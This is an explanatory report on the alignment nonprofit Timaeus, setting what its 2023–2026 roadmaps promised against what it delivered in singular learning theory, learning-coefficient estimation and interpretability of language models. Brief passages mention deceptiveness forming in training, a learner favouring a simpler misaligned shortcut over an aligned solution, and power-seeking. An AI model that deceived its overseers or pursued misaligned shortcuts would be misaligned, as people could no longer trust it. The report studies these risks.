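# Timaeus's progress reports and research roadmaps, 2023 to 2026: what was promised and what was delivered

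## What did Timaeus set out to test, and what did it promise at the start?

Timaeus was a nonprofit research organisation that worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It launched in October 2023 and merged into a larger organisation in June 2026. Its researchers tried to turn singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators in Japan had developed over about two decades, into tools for understanding what neural networks learn. They worked in public from the beginning, publishing a plan with a timetable and a list of ways it could fail, and later progress reports and grant accounts, so readers can compare what they expected with what they produced.

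Timaeus's launch post listed a core team of four. Jesse Hoogland, who had trained in theoretical physics, was executive director. Stan van Wingerden, formerly chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, ran operations and finances. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London, handled strategy and outreach. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, was research director, and the scientific programme was largely his. Hoogland told Filan in episode *38.2* of the podcast AXRP that Murfet was the person who really put forward the idea of applying SLT to alignment. At that time Murfet and his students concentrated on theory, while Timaeus leaned towards applications. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.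 He, Hoogland and van Wingerden later joined the founding team of Resolution, which absorbed Timaeus.

The first research money came through Manifund, a funding platform that gives experts, called regrantors, budgets to spend on projects they choose. Timaeus put the grant at $142,000. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund's own review of its grants, put it at $143,200 from four regrantors. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland and was an adviser to Timaeus at its launch. Richardson counts that inside knowledge as a strength of the grant, but it also means that the early endorsement came from someone who already knew Hoogland.

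### Singular models and the learning coefficient

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the data. Much of classical statistics assumes a "regular" model, in which any change to the parameters changes the model's behaviour. Neural networks don't meet this assumption. For example, with a common type of unit called a ReLU, doubling the weights going into the unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. A model whose parameters can change without affecting its behaviour is called "singular".

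In episode *31* of the same podcast, Murfet told Filan (2024) that different solutions have different amounts of slack, and that the trade-off between them is central to SLT. His simplest illustration is a model with ten parameters. Suppose the loss near one solution looks like a sum of ten squares, one for each parameter, so that moving in any direction raises the loss. Near another solution, the loss might be a sum of only eight squares, which leaves two directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss. The second solution is more degenerate and, in SLT's sense, simpler.

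The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, quantifies this. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it using the volume of parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. For the bowl-shaped loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so cutting the tolerance by a factor of 16 cuts the volume by 16. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, so the same cut only halves the volume. A low λ therefore means that many settings near the solution are almost as good, and that specifying one of them takes less information. In a regular model with d parameters, λ equals d/2, so Murfet's two solutions have λ = 5 and λ = 4. In a singular model, λ can be far below d/2, and it depends on the data as well as the network. Researchers usually have to estimate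 it by sampling parameter settings near the trained model.

### The free energy formula

SLT describes Bayesian learning. Instead of settling on one set of parameters, a Bayesian learner gives every possible setting a probability, the posterior, and revises those probabilities as data arrive. To find how much of the posterior sits in the region around a given solution, one adds up the unnormalised posterior weight in that region, takes the logarithm and reverses the sign. The result is the region's free energy, F. A lower F means more posterior probability. Watanabe's central result, in simplified form, is

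F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of data samples, L is the average loss per sample at the best point in the region, λ is the learning coefficient there, and log is the natural logarithm. The full formula has further terms that grow more slowly or stay bounded. The term nL is a penalty for inaccuracy and λ log n a penalty for complexity. Because n grows much faster than log n, accuracy wins in the end, but with few data a crude and simple solution can have the lower free energy.

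In an invented example, solution A has loss 0.10 and λ = 20. Solution B is a little more accurate, with loss 0.09, but more complex, with λ = 60.

| Samples (n) | F for A | F for B | Most of the posterior is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,184 | 1,453 | A |
| 43,000 | 4,513 | 4,510 | the crossover |
| 100,000 | 10,230 | 9,691 | B |

The two free energies cross at about 43,000 samples. The change is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on F. Just past the crossover, another thousand samples multiply the odds in favour of B by more than 8,000. This is a phase transition in the sense of SLT, a shift of the posterior from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate. In a regular model, by contrast, the posterior only narrows around a single answer.

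Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a tiny network that has to represent several features in fewer internal dimensions. With six features and two dimensions, its solutions arrange the features as the corners of regular polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. The free energy formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at roughly 600 samples, and Chen and colleagues saw it between 600 and 700 when they sampled from the posterior. This is good evidence for the theory in the Bayesian setting it describes, in a system small enough to work out the coefficients by hand.

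### Why a sudden change in training is something else

Engineers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than Bayesian inference. SGD starts from one parameter setting and adjusts it in small steps to reduce the loss, computing each step from a batch of data. In the example above, a whole probability distribution shifts as the amount of data changes, whereas SGD moves a single point as the number of steps grows. A sudden drop in the loss during training, which many researchers also call a phase transition, may therefore have nothing to do with a crossing of free energies.

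In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the July 2023 post that set out the research plan, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues acknowledged that phase transitions over training had an "unclear scientific status", since physics has no notion of a phase transition for an individual particle, and one training run is like one particle. They conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training were nonetheless genuine transitions in the sense of singular learning theory (SLT). Their reason was that the shape of the loss landscape governs both where the posterior concentrates and where SGD slows down or speeds up.

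The toy model supports a weaker claim. Chen and colleagues found that the same polygons explained both the Bayesian phases and the plateaus in training, and that training moved from inaccurate, simple solutions to accurate, complex ones. But they stated that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition. The switch from pentagon to hexagon was clear in the posterior but never appeared in their training runs, and a barrier between two solutions can stop SGD from crossing even when the posterior has moved. They hypothesised only that the transitions that do occur in training have underlying Bayesian transitions. Their analysis favoured this hypothesis for most of the transitions they observed and was inconclusive for two.

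The link has remained a conjecture. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) attributes the resemblance to an "as-yet-unknown principle", and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), written largely by Timaeus researchers, still calls the connection to SGD conjectural. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to favour singular solutions, although the experimental evidence that it does is growing. Timaeus was therefore relying on an empirical regularity that its mathematics did not guarantee.

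### The July 2023 plan

Murfet told Filan that when Gietelink Oldenziel first asked him what SLT could do for alignment, he said he did not think it was useful. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment, and by the middle of 2023 he had worked out an analogy with developmental biology. Biologists understand an organism partly by following its growth from an embryo, and perhaps one could understand a trained network by following how its structure forms. A year later, he said the proposal had been "quite speculative" at the time.

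Hoogland and colleagues named this approach developmental interpretability in the July post. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, usually after training has finished. They wanted to follow training one phase transition at a time. They believed that enough of what a network learns arrives in transitions, though not all of it, to make transitions a useful way of organising the subject. They hoped to detect a structural change, trace it to a subset of the weights, and so tell safety evaluators when and where to look. In the best case, developers could step in, or abort training, before a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness had formed.

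John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the post understated its case. He argued in a comment that transitions matter most for safety because extrapolation fails there, while between them a model changes slowly enough for people to see where it is heading.

The plan had two near-term phases. Phase 1 was to be six months of sanity checks, and Phase 2 the building of new theoretical and experimental measures that would give finer information about the structures formed in transitions. The team then asked for money for Phase 1 on Manifund. Between them the post and the proposal promised:

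- a complete analysis of phase transitions in the toy model of superposition, the small network described above, on which preliminary work already existed;
- a similar analysis of induction heads, components of language models that continue a pattern which has appeared earlier in the text;
- a study of other models, from vision to code, that were known to contain identifiable circuits. The researchers would detect transitions, examine the network at each one, and compare what they found with the structures present at the end of training;
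- within that study, an attempt to sort the weights at each transition into state variables and control variables, terms from the mathematics of sudden change, where control variables set the conditions and state variables jump in response;
- a confidential assessment of whether the work might speed up AI capabilities, which only the funding proposal mentions.

The team measured its output in papers submitted to conferences or journals. It wrote that after six months it should have a "clear idea of whether developmental interpretability has legs". This test was qualitative, and the people who had proposed the idea would apply it themselves. Hoogland and colleagues told their readers that they would learn whether the agenda was viable, but in the proposal the team told funders that it expected enough evidence "to confirm" that it was.

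The post did list four ways the agenda might fail, under the heading "Axes of Failure". Transitions might be too infrequent, with large structures such as induction heads forming suddenly while almost everything else built up gradually. They might be too frequent, occurring almost constantly somewhere in the weights, with no good way to pick out those that matter. They might be too large, involving so much of the model that researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network every time. Or the structures they produced might be too isolated from one another to combine into an account of the finished model. The post offered evidence only on the third possibility, citing among other things work which found that classifiers learn mostly within a small, slowly changing part of their parameter space.

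All four possibilities concern what transitions would look like once found. They don't include the mismatch between Bayesian learning and SGD, which the post discusses at length elsewhere. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, later reviewed the post and thought the agenda was one of the most interesting in the field, but that the theory still lacked an account of how ideal Bayesian inference relates to SGD. She was also not convinced that phase transitions deserved the central place. She would have put more weight on explaining why networks generalise to new data, which SLT might do with or without phase transitions.

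Timaeus made its boldest promises in the funding proposal. The team expected "concrete new techniques for AI alignment within the next two years", meaning by the second half of 2025, and expected developmental interpretability to become one of the main branches of technical alignment research within a few years. They judged the risk of advancing capabilities to be quite low for the first year but were less confident about the longer term.

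By October, Timaeus had widened its aims in its launch post. It planned to create "understanding-based evals", which would test how a model reaches its performance as well as how well it performs. It hoped to pilot a university course in Melbourne on mathematical methods in AI safety in late 2024, and it committed to setting up institutional arrangements for handling capability risk by the end of the research sprint. It also repeated the strongest criticism it knew of, which was that although transitions exist in neural network training, nobody yet knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment.

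### What the documents were for

Most of these documents were also meant to attract collaborators or funding. The July agenda post explained a research idea and invited readers to join projects and a follow-up meeting. In the launch post, Timaeus introduced itself, said it could use another $500,000, and announced a plan to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went well. Hoogland told Richardson that because the Manifund grant was public, other funders could see who was backing the work and why, and that he was fairly sure this had helped secure later grants. Richardson was himself inviting donors to Manifund's next round while he judged its earlier grants.

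In its progress reports, the first in February 2024 and another a year later, Timaeus told the field and its donors what had come of its plans, while it still needed support. Hiring posts described the research to potential recruits, which gave Timaeus a reason to emphasize momentum. Grant proposals had to make the next project look achievable, partly by citing past results. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a second request to Manifund, opened by stating that the 2023 grant had "validated" developmental interpretability. Close-outs are the least promotional of these documents because they account for money already spent. The team had already merged into Resolution when it wrote *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) for that second project. It reported that it had asked for $670,000, received $80,680, and not tried to complete all four of the projects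 it had proposed.

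## How did the first progress report judge the original idea?

*Timaeus's First Four Months*, from February 2024, reported that Timaeus had become "substantially more confident in the research agenda". It had started with two main uncertainties. The first was whether SLT was useful in deep learning at all, meaning whether researchers could estimate its central quantities, such as the LLC, at sufficient scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models. The second was whether structure in neural networks forms in phase transitions, how common those transitions are, and whether researchers can detect them.

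The report listed four papers as evidence. According to the report, the first two, the paper that introduced the LLC estimator and Chen and colleagues' study of the toy model of superposition, were mostly or entirely complete before Timaeus launched in October 2023. Only the other two came from the four months' work. One was on estimating the LLC in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between layers, and the other was on small transformers. The toy-model study still counts towards the July 2023 plan, which had promised to complete it.

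### The evidence from the toy model

Chen and colleagues studied training in the toy model, whose solutions are polygons, by starting SGD near a square solution and running it for 4,500 passes over 1,000 examples. They chose this starting point so that the runs would pass through poor solutions early and the transitions would be easy to see. Each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC, a pattern they called "opposing staircases".

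The most advanced runs went from squares to the pentagon and then to a variant of the pentagon in which an unused feature has a positive bias. This variant is as complex as the hexagon but less accurate, with a loss of 0.0618. The LLC therefore tracked training well in this system, even though SGD never switched to the hexagon as the posterior did.

### Ten stages in two small transformers

The newer evidence came from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how models acquire in-context learning, a model's ability to improve at a task using material in the input, without changing its weights. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on linear regression, where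 each input contains example pairs generated by a hidden linear rule and the model has to predict the next output.

They saved copies of each model during training, estimated the LLC of each copy, and drew a boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off. The period between two boundaries is a stage. They then used separate tests to find out what the model had learned in each one. Both models went through five stages. For the language model they were as follows, where a token is a word or part of a word:

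| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short sequences, using word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First half of the induction circuit |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

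In the regression model, the LLC rose by 21.4 as the model learned to make the best guess without using the examples, and then by 149 as it learned to use them. It fell by 12.3 and 44.1 over the next two stages. In those stages, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many of the weights in its normalisation layers went to zero. The researchers again found no significant change in the last stage.

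The method's main attraction is that researchers can use the LLC without knowing in advance what the model will learn. Many of the boundaries don't show up in the loss, and the order of the stages was the same in all five regression runs. The agreement with the separate tests is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because earlier researchers had already found induction heads in the architecture used for the language model, so the team knew what to test for. The tests also showed that the heads that later formed the circuit began to work together near the start of the second stage, thousands of steps before their characteristic attention patterns emerged.

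As a second method, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the models' outputs over training. They reduced these to a few dimensions with principal component analysis and looked for moments when the path turned in every projection at once. In the language model they found two, at about 7,000 and 17,700 steps, close to two of the LLC boundaries. Timaeus counted this as some evidence that its approach could lead to methods for automatically eliciting a model's capabilities. A month later, in *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a companion post to the paper, Hoogland (2024) was more cautious, warning that random walks produce similar-looking curves and that the study of these turning points needed many more sanity checks.

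### From phase transitions to developmental stages

Timaeus acknowledged in the progress report that the newly found transitions were "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps". It said they were consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense, but it would now call them developmental stages, as developmental biologists do. It expected enough of the important structure, though not all structure, to form in such stages for developmental interpretability to be viable.

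This claim is weaker than the one in the July 2023 plan, which relied on distinct events. Stages cover all of training, so dividing a run into stages does not show that anything happened suddenly. One stage of the regression model lasted 194,000 of the 500,000 training steps. John Wentworth's argument that extrapolation fails at transitions doesn't apply to a stage that long.

The plan also included the conjecture that most sudden changes in training were transitions in SLT's sense. When Timaeus launched, a reader asked in the comments whether anyone had established this outside toy models, pointing out that a loss curve can be S-shaped without any change in which solution minimises an energy. Someone replying on behalf of the research agenda conceded that nobody had established it, but said that one could be reasonably confident in it. They added that, with enough data, the only real obstruction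 is that the LLC has to be higher after the transition than before.

Three of the ten stages fail that test. In the language model's third stage and the regression model's third and fourth, the loss and the LLC both fell. According to the free energy formula, a solution with a lower loss and a lower LLC has lower free energy at every sample size, so the posterior never switches to it unless the formula's smaller terms change the result. The other seven stages have the right pattern, a falling loss and a rising LLC, but this is only indirect evidence. The paper has no experiment like the toy-model one in which Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior and saw it switch.

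It is also unclear what an LLC estimate means in the middle of training, because the LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss. In *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, Hoogland called using the estimator away from a minimum a "slight sleight of hand", since the gradients of a realistic language model never come close to zero. The team's working hypothesis was that at a boundary the model sits at a critical point for some subset of the data. Even deep linear networks, which are simpler, have this problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the field's open problems, explains that their plateaus lie at saddles, where some directions still lead downhill. The volume of settings that do at least nearly as well then doesn't shrink to zero, so the definition breaks down. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the broader objection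 that, for networks with very many parameters, SLT's approximation can have very large errors at any finite amount of data.

There is still evidence that the stages were real. The LLC estimates were stable throughout training when the team kept the sampler close enough to the model's current weights, and most of the stage boundaries lined up with changes that other tests detected. The LLC did well at detecting change, but the experiments gave much less support to the explanation of why it works.

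The team's own wording also became more cautious. In February 2024, Timaeus described the basic premises of its agenda as "now validated". The first version of the paper stated that in-context learning "emerges in transformers in discrete developmental stages". Hoogland, Wang and colleagues published a revised version in July 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, which calls the stages "approximate" and the findings "suggestive evidence". They reported similar stages in further training runs, and found that standard measures of curvature did not show the same clear boundaries in the regression model. But they also wrote that the hypothesised link between the geometry of the loss landscape and a model's development had so far been validated only in toy models, and that no existing theory explained the stages in which the LLC falls.

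Vanessa Kosoy's doubts about the central role of transitions fit this record. In her review of the July 2023 plan, she also asked for two additions to the theory, neither of which the move from transitions to stages supplied. The first was a version of SLT for a learning algorithm that computers can run, since exact Bayesian inference is intractable. She suggested looking for a geometric quantity that controls how long such an algorithm takes to converge, as the learning coefficient controls how much data a Bayesian learner needs. The second was an account of what makes particular architectures, such as transformers, special among singular models. She thought that with both, SLT would straightforwardly become the theory for understanding deep learning.

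### The close-out of the first grant

The team reported on its first grant in an undated update on Manifund. It called the project "a major success" and said that the main predictions of SLT and developmental interpretability had been "validated in a number of different settings". It then went through the Phase 1 deliverables one by one, and the results it listed were more modest than this overall assessment.

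| Promised for Phase 1 | Position at the close-out |
|---|---|
| Complete the analysis of the toy model of superposition | Done for the case of two hidden dimensions |
| Analyse induction heads in a similar way | Done in one small language model, as stages |
| Detect transitions in diverse models with known circuits | Partly done, mainly in two small transformers |
| Sort the weights at each transition into state and control variables | Not done; planned for "the next few months" |
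| Examine the network at each transition and compare with its final structure | Some analysis done, more under way |
| Assess capability risk confidentially | Outsiders cannot check |

The missing item, sorting the weights, took up only one line but was important to the plan. It would have tied each transition to particular parts of the network, so that safety evaluators would know where to look as well as when. An LLC for the whole model indicates only when to look, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they expected only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to stand out in it.

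"Major success" fairly describes six months of exploratory work that produced a usable instrument and two substantial papers, but it is too strong a verdict on the hypothesis. In its plan, the team had asked whether developmental interpretability "has legs". It could reasonably answer yes, but it had not specified in advance what result would have meant no.

### The promised update and the two new programmes

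Timaeus wrote that it was impatient to connect its research with the central problems of alignment. It announced two new programmes alongside developmental interpretability, promised an outline of the new agenda "in the coming months", and said it would report further results in late May 2024.

The team's posts on the Alignment Forum include no such report. The next posts there after the March 2024 post on stages were a call for two research assistants and then, in February 2025, a review of the whole of 2024. The team may have shared news elsewhere. Murfet discussed SLT's possible benefits for alignment and its open problems at length with Filan in an interview released on 7 May, but this was not a progress report.

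Timaeus called the first new programme structural generalization. The aim was to study how a model's predictions change when its inputs differ from the training data, and which internal structures cause those changes. The team expected this to require new theory and to lead eventually to tools for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means finding cases where a model produces its output through an unusual internal mechanism.

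Skalse (2023) had already argued, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise. His counterexample was a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that represents polynomials of degree four. SLT applies to it, but the functions it rates as low in complexity need not be the ones a person would find simple. Murfet answered that the learning coefficient measures something else, namely how hard it is to refine an almost correct set of parameters within a given model. He thought SLT came close to explaining how models with too many parameters *can* generalise, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular *do*. He accepted that some enthusiasts believed SLT had already explained the latter, and called Skalse's complaint about the messaging fair. Skalse agreed that the polynomial example was pathological, and that in neural networks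 a low learning coefficient almost certainly goes with simplicity.

In that exchange, Murfet said the value of SLT lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and that it might later help with generalisation. Three months later, Timaeus had softened its claim about transitions and made generalisation a separate research programme.

The nearest thing to the promised outline came a year after the progress report. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that alignment requires understanding how training data shape the structures inside a model, and how those structures determine its behaviour in new situations. Most alignment techniques change the training data or their effective distribution, either directly, as in fine-tuning on chosen examples, or less directly, as in training on human preferences. But two networks can perform equally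 well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and then behave differently elsewhere, so testing performance alone cannot establish that a model is safe.

Their sharpest argument applies the free energy formula to this problem. Suppose the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that an aligned solution has the lowest loss, but a misaligned shortcut is simpler. Ignoring the smaller terms, a Bayesian learner will prefer the shortcut as long as

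n / log n < (λ_aligned − λ_shortcut) / (L_shortcut − L_aligned)

The left-hand side grows with n, so even a perfect specification may fail if there are too few data.

To apply this to real training, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have to assume that SGD moves from one solution to another over time much as the posterior does with more data. Their main evidence is the study of transient structure in regression transformers, where training first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one. In that case, however, the simple solution generalised and the complex one had memorised its training tasks. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on which solution is simpler, and nobody yet knows how to measure that for human values.

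They also answer two objections. The first is that trial and error will be enough. They reply that steam engines also began with tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed pressures and temperatures to extremes. The second is that the necessary understanding is out of reach. They point to the interpretable structure that researchers have already found in large language models, but admit that the degree of understanding safety requires may be unattainable.

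*You Are What You Eat* is a position paper that offers a research direction rather than the new theory that structural generalization needed. Around the time it appeared, Hoogland wrote in a forum comment that existing SLT results concerned data like the training data, and that the team was working on the harder case of data unlike it but had "not put anything out publicly about this yet". In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* still listed a predictive theory of generalization beyond the training distribution as an open problem.

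The second programme, the geometry of program synthesis, was new to Timaeus's agenda, but *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) had already treated programs as singularities, the degenerate points that SLT studies. The paper had also shown that the length of a program's shortest description limits its learning coefficient. Timaeus hoped the approach would explain the inductive biases of learning systems, meaning which of several adequate solutions they tend to find, and that these biases would in turn explain phenomena such as goal-directedness and power-seeking.

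This programme did produce new mathematics. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) start from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads the code of another program from a tape and runs it. They let the machine misread each entry of the code with some probability. Varying these probabilities turns the separate programs into points in a continuous space, where a program has a loss and a learning coefficient, as a neural network does.

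For each code entry i and input x, they count the ways a single misreading of that entry makes the answer wrong, and call this number gᵢ(x). The curvature of the landscape at the program, in the directions i and j, is twice the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs. The point is degenerate if the effects of some entries overlap completely, but not if every entry affects the answers independently of the others. A program that corrects its own errors gives the right answer despite a misreading, which makes many of the leading terms vanish and puts an upper limit on its learning coefficient.

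Two programs can therefore give identical answers and still have different geometry, so a Bayesian learner may favour one over the other because of how it works inside. This is an advance in understanding inductive bias, and it gives some theoretical support to reading a network's structure from its loss landscape. It is still far from addressing power-seeking. Murfet and Troiani's three examples are error correction, programs that handle different inputs along separate paths, and a small machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A.

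## How far did the methods move from toy models to large language models?

By September 2026, Timaeus and its successor, Resolution, had published measurements on models with up to 9 billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the small language model of early 2024. They had not published any on models with around a hundred billion parameters, the size Timaeus repeatedly named as its goal. Their most detailed survey of a language model's internal structure covered a model with only 14 million parameters.

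### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Researchers can't directly compute the volume of low-loss settings around a large network, so they sample it. Lau and colleagues start at the trained parameters, w*, and take many small steps. Each one is an SGD step with two additions, a pull back towards w* and some random noise:

Δw = (ε/2) [γ(w* − w) − nβ∇L(w)] + noise with variance ε

Here ε is the step size, γ is the strength of the pull towards w*, and n is again the number of samples. The inverse temperature, β, sets how heavily the loss counts against the noise. After discarding the early steps, they average the loss over the remaining settings, subtract the loss at w*, and scale the difference:

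estimated λ = nβ [average L(w) − L(w*)], with β = 1/log n

With a million samples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. If the loss hardly rises, the LLC is low.

A formula from Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, helps to explain the scaling. If the loss is bowl-shaped, a direction with curvature μ contributes

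½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. A steep direction contributes almost ½ and a flat one nothing, so a regular model with d steep directions gets d/2, as it should. But the answer also depends on γ. When nβμ equals γ, the direction contributes only ¼. If the pull is too strong, shallow directions drop out of the count, and if it is too weak, the sampler can wander off to a different part of the landscape.

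Older samplers computed the gradient over the whole dataset at every step, which is far too slow for modern models. Using small batches requires much less computation but doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) therefore compared the two approaches in small ReLU networks and found almost identical estimates. It also tested the small-batch method on deep linear networks, whose true learning coefficients are known from theory, and recovered them in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues had previously recovered known values only in toy models with two parameters. At about 2 million parameters, they had shown that repeated runs agreed, but not that the estimates were correct.

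*Timaeus in 2024*, the organisation's review of that year, lists three difficulties in scaling sampling to larger models. Sampling needs more memory than training, although spreading the model and data over several processors kept this manageable. Larger models might also have needed an impractical number of draws, but the team found that a few hundred, spread over a handful of separate runs, often gave consistent results. The noise and the pull must also be tuned in addition to the training settings, and trying every combination on a large model soon takes too much computing. The team made the results less sensitive to these settings by borrowing from optimisers such as RMSProp, which adapt the step size for each parameter. A later benchmark, *From Global to Local* (2025), supports this choice, since adaptive samplers gave its best LLC estimates on deep linear networks.

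Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so consistent estimates could still be wrong. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked the estimates indirectly in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They took models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training, and measured how far they could compress each copy before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated LLCs were harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each weight in fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This is better evidence that the estimates rank models correctly than that their absolute values are right.

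### From one number to a map of the model

Researchers can't tell from a single number for the whole model which part has changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues narrowed the measurement in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024). They varied the weights of only one component, and they measured the loss on a chosen kind of data. They applied this to the attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, in the 3-million-parameter language model from the study of stages.

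Two induction heads had nearly identical refined LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a much higher refined LLC on computer code, so the team predicted that it had partly specialised in code. They then disabled each head in turn and checked which of the model's predictions worsened most. As expected, these involved more punctuation and special characters for the head with the higher LLC on code than for the other head.

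Susceptibilities go further by measuring how each component responds to a small change in the data. For a component C and a token y that follows a context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

where φ_C measures the rise in loss from varying C's weights alone, ℓ_xy is the loss on that one token, and L is the average loss. The covariance runs over parameter settings sampled near the trained model. Giving the token more weight in the data would favour the settings that predict it well, and if φ_C tends to be high or low in those settings, its average shifts. Researchers can therefore predict the effect of a change in the data without retraining the model.

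Baker, Wang and colleagues introduced susceptibilities in *Structural Inference* (April 2025), again on a model of 3 million parameters. They arranged the values in a table, with a row for each token in context and a column for each attention head, and used a standard matrix decomposition to find which groups of rows and columns varied together. One pairing linked repeated patterns in the text to the heads of the induction circuit.

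This result bears on two promises about circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation. In February 2024, Timaeus expected to reach a verdict on automated circuit discovery by the middle of that year. In its July 2024 hiring post, Timaeus gave no verdict and wrote only that the work "builds towards" tools for identifying structure automatically. In October, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues reported a previously unknown circuit, which predicts common sequences of three or four tokens. They found it by forming a hypothesis about how the heads cooperate, designing refined LLC measurements to test it, and confirming the result with other techniques, so the discovery was not automated.

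In early 2025, Timaeus expected its methods to lead to new circuit-discovery techniques within the year. It met this expectation on a small scale. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, published in September, Hoogland (2025) explained that one component of the decomposition separated the induction heads from the other heads, and that the next picked out the heads of the circuit found in October 2024. The method recovered both circuits from the data, but researchers already knew about them, and the model was tiny. Finding unknown circuits in a large model would be a harder test.

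In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the search for structure to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and grouped the tokens that the model responded to in similar ways. This gave 510 clusters, most of them easy to interpret. For example, an asterisk used for multiplication fell into different clusters from one used for formatting, while different variable names following a multiplication sign shared a cluster.

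About half of the clusters, 259, matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Pythia-70M. Sparse autoencoders are the more familiar tool, and they decompose a model's internal activity. The agreement suggests that the clusters are not just products of the new method, although they came from a different model.

Gordon and colleagues also checked the clusters in Pythia models of 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Tokens that belonged together in the smallest model stayed close in the larger ones. But when they searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. A larger model presumably responds to more patterns, so a falling count suggests that the method misses more of them. They suggest several possible reasons, including that sampling is harder with more parameters and that a larger model's many responses make the clusters harder to separate. They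 acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the method at frontier scale.

The largest model that the group sampled is a 9-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma 2. A reward model scores other models' answers during training. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) computed the model's susceptibilities, which measured how its losses on sections of a benchmark would respond to changes in the training data. They did not examine attention heads or other components. The paper shows that the sampling can be useful at that size, but not that researchers can map the inside of such a model. It also includes a 27-billion-parameter model, but the team reused data weights calculated on the 9-billion model instead of sampling the larger one.

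### Aims and results

The table separates what Timaeus said about scale from the measurements that it and its collaborators published.

| Date | Aim or claim | Published measurement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Analyse GPT-2 by the end of the year | LLC in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters (Furman and Lau) |
| July 2024 | Some experience with GPT2-small; study models of 1–10 billion | |
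| October 2024 | | Refined LLCs in a 3-million-parameter language model |
| February 2025 | Already at "billions of parameters"; tens of billions in 2025, possibly hundreds | |
| April 2025 | | Susceptibilities in a 3-million-parameter language model |
| October 2025 | | LLC in language models of up to 6.9 billion (Urdshals and colleagues) |
| January 2026 | Spectroscopy on models of up to 20 billion | Clusters at 14 million, with checks up to 1.4 billion (Gordon and colleagues) |
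| September 2026 | | Susceptibilities in a 9-billion-parameter reward model |

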